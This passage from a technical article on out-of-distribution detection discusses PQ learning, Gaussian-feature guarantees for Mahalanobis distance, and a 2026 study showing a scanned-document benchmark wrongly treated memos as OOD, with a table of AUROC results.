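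The unlabelled sample must also contain the kinds of OOD input that will appear later. If a new fault begins next month, last month's photographs contain no examples of it. Fang and colleagues mention PQ learning, a related theory in which the detector learns from the test inputs themselves. This deals with new faults, but the detector has to wait for a batch of test inputs.

### Guarantees against stated alternatives

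Another response is to stop trying to detect every possible Q. Morteza and Li (2022), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, assume Gaussian features and derive guarantees that improve the further OOD inputs are from the normal classes.

In the 768-dimensional example, if the covariance stays the same and the mean shifts by at least 12 standard deviations in any direction, Mahalanobis distance catches at least 96% of OOD inputs at α = 5%. The user does not have to know the direction. But this guarantee does not cover smaller shifts or OOD inputs that are less spread out than normal ones, and no test on normal data can confirm that future OOD inputs will meet its conditions.

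### Faulty benchmarks

Some apparent failures come from test inputs that are not OOD. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, came across an example while testing a detector on a benchmark of scanned documents. The benchmark treated memos as OOD, but the network's training data and the detector's normal sample both included memos as a class. A good detector should therefore accept memos, but the benchmark counted accepting them as an error.

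Balachandran then removed the memos from the training data and retrained the network. The table gives the AUROC before and after. The perturbation score measures how the features change when parts of the network are switched off.

| Detector | Memos in the training data | Memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation score | 0.326 | 0.911 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.555 | 0.937 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.634 | 0.924 |
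| Linear classifier trained with OOD labels | 1.000 | 0.985 |

The mistake explains this failure but not the general pattern. Balachandran describes the finding as complementing that of Li and colleagues. Across 19 settings without the mistake, a linear classifier trained with OOD labels had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector fitted to normal data alone matched it. In one test with newsgroup posts, the classifier reached 0.88, while the other detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60.

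Balachandran also checked 24 standard pairs of normal and OOD datasets for signs of the same mistake. Only CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set showed any, which Balachandran attributes to the difficulty of the pair.
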